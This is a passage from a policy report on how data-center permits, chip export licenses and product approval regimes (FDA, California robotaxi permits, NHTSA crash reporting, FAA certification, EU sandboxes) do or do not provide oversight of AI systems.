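Because the evaluation clause used the word "run," it would have covered models that the company used only internally and models trained elsewhere and moved to the site.

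The departments had to include the conditions only as far as they judged them consistent with their legal authority and with national security or the public interest. The order did not specify what would happen if an evaluation found a serious danger. The government might have ended the lease of a company that refused to cooperate, but a company that cooperated would not have broken any condition, even if the result was alarming. A developer could also avoid the conditions by building on private land.

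### What Executive Order 14318 dropped

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before construction was due to begin on any of the sites. He did so in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) described the old order as saddling data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The old order did have demanding terms on clean power and labor, but that description doesn't fit its terms on model evaluation and the security of model weights, which the revocation also removed.

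| Condition for federal sites in Order 14141 | What officials would have gained | Equivalent in Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of planned frontier training | Early knowledge of what a company meant to train, and where | None |
| Security standards that covered model weights | A duty they could enforce through the lease | Only "security and force protection considerations" for leases on military land |
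| Evaluation agreement with the AI Safety Institute | Cooperation in testing models trained, run or stored at the site | None |
| Recurring national security assessments | An updated view as the models changed | None |
| Reports on investors | Warning of foreign influence | None |
| Regulations on protecting hardware | Rules with penalties | None |

The resulting gap in oversight is small because the conditions would have applied to only a handful of sites and had not taken effect. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers now provide some of the evaluations, but no federal rule has replaced the training descriptions or the enforceable duty to protect model weights. The Defense and Energy departments can still write such terms into a lease, since Order 14318 does not forbid it, but they are no longer instructed to do so.

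Order 14318 also changed the government's bargaining position. Under the old order, developers got faster permits by accepting the conditions. The new order offers faster permits without those conditions, on both private and federal land. A permitting reform can thus weaken a safety condition even if it contains no provisions on AI models. In a hypothetical case where ordinary permitting takes 24 months and permitting on a federal site takes 10, a developer may well agree to have its models tested in exchange for saving 14 months. If a reform cuts ordinary permitting to 12 months, the federal site saves only two, and the developer may prefer to build elsewhere.

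### Shorter reviews and the permitting law of December 2026

The new order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. It tells agencies to create more categorical exclusions, which exempt whole types of project from detailed NEPA review. Federal loans and grants that cover less than half of a project's cost will normally not trigger a review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must change its rules on air, water and toxic substances to help speed up permits, and the Army must consider a general permit for data center projects.

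In September 2025 the EPA announced that it would let companies without an air permit start building the parts of a plant that emit nothing. This saves months, but by the time officials decide whether to permit the turbines, the company may have spent billions on the building around them, which makes refusal harder.

Congress then made much larger changes. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9, 2026, to take up the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), according to Business Standard's *US Senate advances bill to fast-track data centre, energy project permits*. The House approved it 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later. The act applies to energy and infrastructure projects generally, and most of its text does not concern AI.

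According to National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*, the law narrows the set of projects that need a NEPA review and gives opponents 150 days to sue. If a court finds that an agency broke NEPA, it will normally send the decision back to the agency to correct within 180 days while construction continues. The law firm Foley & Lardner adds in *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) that only people who commented on a project and allege direct harm can bring a NEPA claim.

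The law also extends deemed approval. Before some federal permits can take effect, a state must certify that the project meets water quality requirements. If the state doesn't act within its deadline, usually a year, the project no longer needs the certificate, and nobody can challenge that result in court. States used to gain time by asking companies to withdraw and resubmit their applications. An EPA rule announced on December 2 ends this practice, according to National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026).

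Environmental groups fear that the law will make unlawful projects impossible to stop. NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* reports that the administration is considering at least 35 data centers on public land, and that a judge halted one in Nevada when officials tried to skip the review. Under the new law, a judge could no longer halt a project for a NEPA violation alone. NRDC also argues that data centers will be able to fill up to two acres of wetland under a general permit, four times the old limit. That claim is doubtful, because National Law Review's list of permits with the higher limit omits the one for commercial buildings. The change may help the pipelines and power lines that serve data centers more than the data centers themselves.

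Supporters of the bill point to permitting delays. WHYY's *House passes bill to speed up energy, infrastructure permits* reports that reviews often take five years or more for wind farms, transmission lines and gas plants. WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* lists among the bill's new mandates a requirement that data centers pay for their grid connections. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat known for his work on climate, helped write the bill.

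BAAJA takes some power over pollution and land away from communities, but the checks it shortens never covered AI models, so shortening them doesn't reduce what anyone learns about models. A less noticed clause could matter more for AI safety in the long run. Agencies may not revoke or reopen a permit in effect on or after November 6, 2026, except in narrow cases, such as a violation, a change in the law or an urgent need to prevent harm to life or the environment. The clause has a good purpose, which is to stop one administration from cancelling projects that another approved, as happened to offshore wind farms. But it also makes it hard to add safety conditions to a data center's permit later. If officials decided in 2028 that data centers should protect model weights to a certain standard, they could not simply add this requirement to existing federal permits. Congress would probably have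 to pass a law first.

### Local opposition

Federal rules have loosened, but resistance has grown where companies want to build. *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports polling in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Heatmap counts disputes in hundreds of towns and describes the issue as dominating the midterm elections.

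Cities and counties can refuse to rezone land, limit noise and water use, or pause new projects with a moratorium. Where local law allows ballot measures, residents can put the question to a vote. NACo's *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act* shows county governments lobbying Congress to preserve their zoning power over data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium. Oregon's senators tried to add a ban on data centers on public land to BAAJA, but KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that Republicans blocked votes on many amendments. Some states have instead passed "right to compute" laws, which limit how far governments may restrict computing.

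A county can block a data center more completely than any federal official can block a model, but it does so because of electricity bills, water or noise. A refusal therefore affects careful and careless developers alike, and the company usually tries again in another county. Enough refusals could slow AI development as a whole, which some people would welcome for safety reasons, but slower construction doesn't help anyone determine whether a particular model is dangerous.

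### xAI's turbines

A permit can miss a lot even on the subject it covers. One example is the data centers that run Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI, now owned by SpaceX, began operating its Colossus data center in South Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024. It needed more electricity than the grid could quickly supply, so it brought in gas turbines. Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*, reports that xAI ran as many as 35 turbines for months without pollution controls. The turbines counted as temporary under a 364-day rule, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper.

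On July 2, 2025, the county health department issued an air permit for 15 permanent turbines. The permit limited emissions and required the best available pollution controls by September 1. Belanger (2025), in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, notes that images showed 24 turbines at the site at the time. xAI later removed the unpermitted turbines, and in December the county's air pollution board voted six to one to uphold the permit after a seven-hour hearing. The permit led to cleaner turbines, created a public record and gave neighbors a chance to object, but it came more than a year after the data center opened.

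xAI repeated the approach across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines supply its second data center, Colossus 2. In July 2025 the state's environmental agency told the company that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and "temporary" and needed no air permit. The company had at least 27 of them by April 2026, when the civil rights organization NAACP sued, and later 69. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the state let some run for five months beyond the usual 12 because the permanent turbines were late.

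The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and called the data center "a matter of paramount national security". Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, 2026. On October 30 she also rejected the company's request, and found that the turbines were not mobile sources. The neighbors have gained little so far. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that the judge had not yet ruled on a request for an injunction, and the state agency says her opinion does not bind it. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that the government asked for permission to appeal on November 30. The company plans to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, so they may be gone before the case ends.

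State officials found a simpler violation almost by chance. At a meeting in July 2026, they realized that the company had already started building on about 30 acres for which it was still seeking water permits, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*. The company has told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million. That is about 0.03% of the $20 billion it plans to spend in Southaven, and far less than a delay of several months might cost.

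A regulator of AI models would face similar problems. In Mississippi, the company could go ahead because the state accepted the disputed label for the turbines. A developer would gain the same advantage by persuading officials that its model fell below a threshold. Delays matter even more for models than for turbines. In 364 days at full speed, a cluster just large enough to fall under the 2023 reporting duty could complete about 30 training runs of 10^26 operations each. If officials order a filter for a turbine a year late, it still reduces pollution from then on, but in that year thieves could have copied the weights of a poorly protected model.

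Even perfect enforcement of the permits would not have given the authorities any information about Grok, because the permits concern nitrogen oxides, soot and runoff. Mississippi Today reports that Grok has helped launch missiles in the conflict with Iran, which is a reason to test it carefully. In court, the federal government cited the data center's importance only to argue for less supervision of the power plant. Order 14141 would not have given the authorities information about Grok either, since the company built on private land.

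### Faster permits in Britain and the EU

Britain and the EU are also speeding up data centers. In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, areas where projects get help with planning permission and power. That April the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, and promised simpler permitting for projects that use energy and water efficiently. This condition concerns resource use, while the EU's duties for powerful models come from the AI Act. Those duties apply wherever the developer trained the model, so faster building permits do not weaken them. The United States has no comparable federal law on models, so losing the lease conditions mattered there.

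### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export licenses give the government power over chips after they leave the country. Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to ship advanced AI chips to China, mainly to limit their military use. In January 2025, in the same week as Order 14141, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule extended the license requirement for these chips worldwide, with large exceptions.

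Companies could have shipped chips fairly freely to 18 close allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained mostly closed. Most other countries, including India and Switzerland, could each have imported roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent through 2027 under the general limit. A data center operator could have exceeded the limit if Commerce approved it as a trusted user. To qualify, it would have had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and report to the department. The largest US cloud companies would also have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

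The rule was the first to control model weights. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set security conditions for storing them in foreign data centers. Published weights were exempt.

These conditions covered security, and the rule did not require anyone to test what a model could do. A developer with poor safety practices could have sent its weights to an approved data center in an allied country, and excellent practices would not have guaranteed a license for a data center elsewhere. The rule did address theft, which can defeat a developer's other safeguards because anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's restrictions.

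On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department thought the rule was too complex and insulted friendly countries by placing them in a second rank. Both complaints had some merit. Nvidia and several governments had objected to the limits, and a country refused American chips might buy Chinese ones. But Commerce stopped enforcing the security standards along with the country limits, when it could have dropped only the limits. The requirement for model weights remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and when the government cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on a private letter.

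The withdrawal left in place the older controls, which depend mainly on the destination and on where the buyer's parent company is based. Commerce has since changed them piece by piece. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 it began to review applications to sell China chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. An outside US laboratory must test these chips before they go to China, but only to confirm their technical performance.

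Security conditions for foreign data centers still exist, but as terms of individual deals. The Commerce Department can tailor these terms to each buyer, but outsiders can't easily compare them. Operators in countries where no license is required have no such terms.

### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

An export license is useful only if officials can find out where the chips go. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was helping Chinese companies get around the export rules. Megaspeed, which had been part of a Chinese gaming company until 2023, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips and placed chips in data centers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted them.

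The Megaspeed case is a good test because a lawful purchase and an unlawful one would look almost the same from outside. Megaspeed could buy chips for a data center in Malaysia without a license if it was an independent Singapore company, but it needed one if its real parent was in China. Smuggling the chips into China would have been illegal in either case. But a Chinese developer could generally rent them over the internet while they stayed in Malaysia, and train a model much as if it owned them.

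Counting the chips in a data center would therefore have detected smuggling but not remote training. An inspector would also have needed the company's ownership records and customer list. The Diffusion Rule would have helped, because a purchase of that size outside the allied countries would have required a license or trusted status, and Commerce could have asked questions before the chips shipped. Under the older rules, the seller first decides whether a license is necessary, and officials may start to investigate only after billions of dollars' worth of chips have left.

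Location verification built into chips would make them harder to smuggle, but it would not show who was using them, or whether that person was training a model to predict how proteins fold or to break into computers.

### Using permits and export licenses for AI safety

People who favor regulating AI through its hardware argue that computing power is the input a government can most easily see and count. Advanced chips are physical objects that a few companies make, and a frontier data center is visible from space, whereas algorithms and data can be copied in seconds. Conditions in a data center's permit can also cover training and internal use, which a license to release a model does not.

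Order 14141 took a sensible approach to AI safety because it gave each task to a body that might be able to do it. The departments that owned the land would enforce the lease, and the AI Safety Institute would handle the evaluations. A county air board could not do this work, and it could not lawfully refuse a turbine over objections to the tenant's AI, since clean air law concerns pollution. BAAJA now makes a similar limit explicit for state water certificates, which may address only water quality. Extending permits to cover AI safety would require a statute that expressly adds it and a competent agency to judge it.

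A condition also works only if developers can't easily avoid it. Only developers willing to have their models tested would have leased federal land, and a reckless company could have built in Southaven instead. A law covering every data center above a certain size would solve this problem within the United States, though some developers might then train abroad. Export licenses could partly address this by attaching the same conditions to chips sent to foreign data centers, as long as buyers had no good alternative to American chips.

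A threshold based on site size would be as rough a proxy for danger as a compute threshold. A company could also avoid it by splitting a training run across several smaller sites, and the threshold would burden data centers that only run old models or weather forecasts. Inspecting what the chips compute would be more precise, but it could expose trade secrets and customers' private data.

For these reasons, a permit is better suited to securing a site than to evaluating a model. It can require protection against theft, a record of who uses the chips, access for inspectors and a tested way to shut the machines down. An environmental review provides none of these, so a government could shorten the review from five years to two and still require them in the same permit.

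## What approval, and faster approval, have done in medicine, road vehicles and aviation

Besides issuing permits for data centers, governments license finished products, some of which now contain AI. The FDA has cleared AI medical devices since 1995, California has issued permits for self-driving cars since 2014, and US aircraft makers have needed approval for new designs since the 1920s. These fields provide plenty of evidence about problems that approval doesn't catch, and some about what happens when officials speed it up or hand part of it to the manufacturer. It is harder to tell how many accidents approval has prevented, because everyone who sells the product has to follow the same rules.

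### How the FDA clears AI devices

The FDA approves new drugs on the basis of clinical trials, but nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through a lighter route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The application is formally a premarket notification, but the process works as licensing because the maker can't sell the device until the FDA agrees.

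Suppose a company has software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. If a competitor already sells similar software, the company can seek FDA clearance by comparing the two products' purpose, technology and accuracy on stored scans. It usually doesn't have to test whether patients recover better. The FDA may have cleared the competitor's product by comparison with an older one, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can carry over from one product to the next. If no comparable device exists, the maker must use a different procedure, called De Novo, and show that its device is safe and effective without relying on such a comparison.

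*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for only half of the devices it examined. For another quarter, the documents stated that no such study had been done. Most of the studies used existing patient data, and only 2% involved randomized trials.

AI software also changes more often than most medical equipment. A change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new application, but a 2022 law lets a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

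The stroke company might plan to retrain its software on scans from more hospitals every six months, and to release a new version only if it still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed test set. It couldn't use the plan to add tumor detection, because that would change the device's intended use. The FDA no longer reviews each update, but it has set the terms in advance. The company runs the tests itself, so if it runs them badly, officials may find out only from an inspection or a failure in a hospital.

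### What the recall studies found

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records as of November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some of them several times. Most of the 182 recall events were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

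The 43.4% figure is a share of recalls, and only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. The comparison with other devices may also exaggerate the problem, because many AI devices were too new to have had late recalls, which makes early recalls a larger share.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the clearance period and the medical specialty. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Another possibility is that large companies have more units in use and better systems for finding faults.

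A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between lacking a clinical study and being recalled. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one, but the gap shrank after adjusting for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no earlier safety reports, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlapped so much that there may be no effect. The physical form of the device mattered more. AI built into equipment had over four times the recall hazard of standalone software, perhaps because equipment has more parts that can fail.

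Both studies count recalls, which depend on someone noticing a fault, so they would not count software that misses tumors undetected. Companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways, so it is unclear how many recalls a requirement for such studies would prevent. Still, the evidence suggests that clearance lets some faulty devices through and that many of the faults appear early. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would let devices reach patients quickly without leaving their performance unconfirmed for years.

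### Software outside FDA review

On January 6, 2026, the FDA reduced the range of software it reviews. A 2016 law had already excluded some programs that advise doctors from review, if the doctor can independently check the basis for the advice. Under the FDA's new guidance on that exclusion, the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) adds that the changes cover certain prediction software and some wearable monitors, and that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software.

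Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. But the guidance keeps many existing policies, and Covington (2026), in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, does not consider it a fundamental shift.

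For the software it does affect, the change removes both a regulatory check and a public record. Even a weak 510(k) application leaves a file and an entry on the FDA's public list of AI devices. Both recall studies started from that list, so researchers could not repeat them for products that never appear on it. Where the FDA has only chosen not to enforce its rules, it can resume enforcement without a new law, but it may have little evidence for deciding when.

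### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

US car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves driving software before sale. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and public use. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Officials can therefore watch a company at one stage before they allow the next.

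In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, effective immediately. It considered the cars an unreasonable risk and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. According to the DMV, the video Cruise played at their first meeting ended before the dragging, which officials learned about from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to do so but had connection problems, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging.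 Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide within days and later paid federal penalties over its reports of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The permit let California take the cars off the road without first proving a defect in court. This worked quickly because Cruise operated the whole fleet and could recall every car to its garages. But the state had approved the expansion less than eight weeks before the crash, and its review had not revealed that the software could mistake a person under the car for a minor side collision. Officials also depended on Cruise for evidence, and they got a crucial part only because another agency had it.

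*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis by Teoh and colleagues in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. This is good evidence about Waymo, which publishes its mileage, but it doesn't measure the effect of permits. Waymo also drives in Arizona, where the rules are lighter than California's, and a careful company might have done as well without the stricter rules.

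### Fewer crashes to report

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes. Its order distinguishes automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, from "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays alert. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) narrowed this reporting requirement, effective June 16, 2025.

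| Type of crash | Original order, 2021 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Either system: death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist involved | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Automated driving: a vehicle needs towing | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Level 2: a vehicle needs towing, but nothing else on the list applies | Report within one day | No report |
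| Automated driving: other property damage | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the hitting |

In the 12 months before the change, companies reported 1,040 Level 2 crashes, more than 800 of them involving Teslas, according to the Associated Press's *Tesla Could Benefit the Most From New NHTSA Rules* (2025). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had complained that the old rules made the company look bad. NHTSA told the AP that only 8% of reports were for towing alone. That would be about 83 crashes a year, though the database column on towing was mostly blank.

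The counts since then can't isolate the new rule's effect. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 537 incidents with automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, even though the criteria narrowed in mid-2025. Fleets were growing fast over this period. Waymo alone doubled its total autonomous miles from 100 million in July 2025 to 200 million in February 2026. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report their mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the counts for every company. For Level 2, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) forecasts up to 3,704 reports a year as the technology spreads, and the missing tow-away crashes will be hard to notice in a total that has more than tripled.

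Much of the 2025 reform was sensible. Companies no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes, and usually only one company has to report each crash. NHTSA estimates that cutting some categories of paperwork saved 5,639 hours a year, or about 51 hours for each of the roughly 110 companies. Dropping the tow-away reports saved far less. The agency estimates that each report takes two hours, so reporting 83 crashes would take the whole industry 166 hours.

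Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argues in *Tesla won't have to report as many Level 2 crashes* (Hawkins, 2025) that these crashes might have been useful as early warnings. Data on driverless cars suggest that the agency may even have kept the towing rule for the wrong vehicles. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Fleet operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Private owners usually call a tow truck because the car is badly damaged, so towing is probably a better sign of a serious crash for Level 2 cars, for which companies no longer have to report it.

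Companies also fail to learn about some crashes, and their duty to report begins only when they receive notice of one. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from Consumer Reports, describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that program to send information about crashes. Consumer Reports wants the duty to cover any company technically able to monitor its vehicles. This would probably fill a larger gap than restoring the tow-away reports.

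### Exemptions for cars without pedals

Federal safety standards are written for cars with human drivers, so a company that wants to sell one without a brake pedal needs an exemption. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted the first such exemption for a commercial robotaxi. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years without meeting certain requirements in eight standards, including those on windshield wipers and rear visibility. In return, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), NHTSA can issue "Operational Authorizations" that expand as the technology matures. These give the agency ongoing control that it doesn't have over ordinary cars.

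That control may not last. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June, NHTSA proposed to apply the rules on brake pedals only to vehicles with manual controls. The existing rule makes little sense for a robotaxi, but it is one reason Zoox had to ask for permission and accept conditions. If NHTSA updates all the standards similarly, later companies may need no exemption, leaving the agency nothing to attach conditions to. Also in June, it withdrew its plan for a voluntary program to evaluate automated driving systems. It has since funded a three-year project to gather data for the first performance standards, so driverless cars could go without either kind of federal check for several years.

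Another change lets a company build its vehicles before it gets an exemption. This could bring robotaxis to market months earlier, but NHTSA would then have to decide whether to exempt a fleet the company had already spent heavily to build.

The crash reports miss some dangers because no collision occurs. For example, a patient can die because a driverless car blocked an ambulance. On July 8, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances.

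### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees do certification work on its behalf, because it can't employ a specialist for every part of an airliner. Under the Organization Designation Authorization program, Boeing chose and paid the staff who checked its designs for the FAA. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in the program.

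The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. As in a 510(k) review, the examination concentrated on what had changed. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which affected how the plane handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The original version acted only in rare high-speed maneuvers, when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were high. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail surface about four times as far and dropped the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could set it off. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about these changes, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

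In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two planes. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

In 2019, a review by US and foreign aviation authorities found that information about MCAS was scattered across Boeing's documents and that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess it independently. In a 2020 report, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and concealment of information, and the FAA's weak oversight. The committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did work for the FAA had perceived undue pressure.

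Delegation was only part of the failure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. By then officials had the information and the power to act. The FAA had also delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. Investigations of two crashes are evidence of how this arrangement failed, but not of whether planes would have been safer on average if government staff had done all the checks.

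Congress kept delegation and tightened it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and its own experts advise them.
- The FAA must validate a maker's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical design features.
- Makers must disclose any system that can change the plane's flight path without a command from the crew.
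- Managers who put pressure on these employees, and companies that hide safety-critical information, face penalties.

The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the other weeks. This is a cautious way to speed up approval, because officials can compare the planes each has certified and reverse the decision if the ones Boeing certified are worse.

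### What carries over to general-purpose models

The FDA is considering how to license medical devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about them (FDA, 2026). These devices accept almost any question, may answer similar questions differently, and change when their makers adjust the model or its instructions. Many rely on another company's general-purpose model, and the device maker may know little about how it was trained, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Since nobody can test every input, the FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify. A device would first take broad tests of knowledge and safe behavior, and its maker would then confirm its performance under realistic clinical conditions.

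That second stage is easier for a medical device than for a general-purpose model, because a hospital can at least describe the work it wants done. For a general-purpose model, an examiner would have to concentrate on a few dangerous capabilities, such as hacking.

Similarity to an earlier product would be a poor basis for approving a new model. Two models from the same company can have nearly identical designs and very different abilities. With the MAX, a change to one piece of software made a familiar aircraft dangerous. Change control plans are more promising, if they specify results instead of changes. A developer can't list everything that retraining will do to a model, but it could agree to repeat certain tests on each update and to ask for permission if a score rose above a set limit. It could then release most updates without waiting, but someone outside the company would need to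 check the tests from time to time.

A suspension like Cruise's would work well for models that run on the developer's own servers, but hardly at all for models whose weights have been published. The gaps in crash reporting suggest that any duty to report AI incidents should also cover how much people use each model, so that officials can calculate incident rates, and that developers should not be able to avoid the duty by choosing not to monitor for incidents. The MAX case suggests that developers whose own staff or hired auditors do the checking should also have to tell those checkers and the government promptly about any late change to what a system can do without human approval.

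The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale, in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. This could be a good trade for many devices. A faulty scan reader harms patients a few at a time, and the maker can correct it once hospitals notice the errors. It would be a much riskier trade for a model that could help someone release a pathogen, because the first failure that monitoring detects might already be a catastrophe.

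## Waivers and regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product. Regulators accept more uncertainty at the start in exchange for closer monitoring. The FDA may take a similar approach to generative AI devices.

Regulators use the term "regulatory sandbox" for two arrangements. In an advisory sandbox, the usual rules still apply, and officials add guidance and supervision. Other sandboxes suspend some rules for the participant, which makes them a form of waiver. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses, makes the same distinction.

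A waiver doesn't always reduce oversight, since officials may learn more from a supervised trial than from the rule they suspended. Judging a sandbox requires knowing whether the authority learns more than it would under the ordinary rule, and who is liable if the trial hurts someone. Liability matters more than usual in a sandbox, because an authority that has promised not to fine a company has one less way to make it careful.

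### The EU's sandboxes

The AI Act's sandboxes are mostly advisory. A company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system before it goes on sale. The company remains liable for damage to other people. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for violating the Act. The authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. The main relaxation is that participants may reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects under strict conditions.

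Officials learn more about a system in a sandbox than they would from the company's self-assessment, which they normally rely on. The authority can find faults before the system goes on sale, while the company can still correct them cheaply. It also writes a report at the end, which the company can use to help show that it complies with the Act.

The 2026 omnibus gave each member state until August 2, 2027, to open at least one sandbox, a year longer than the original Act allowed. Most of the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027, so companies should have at least four months to learn from a sandbox before they must comply. According to the European Parliament, the AI Office may also run a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller firms. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the EU's data protection bodies wanted national privacy authorities directly involved in the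 EU-wide sandbox.

The Act also permits some tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The company needs an approved plan and the consent of the people taking part. Unless national law rules this out, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, even if no official has read it.

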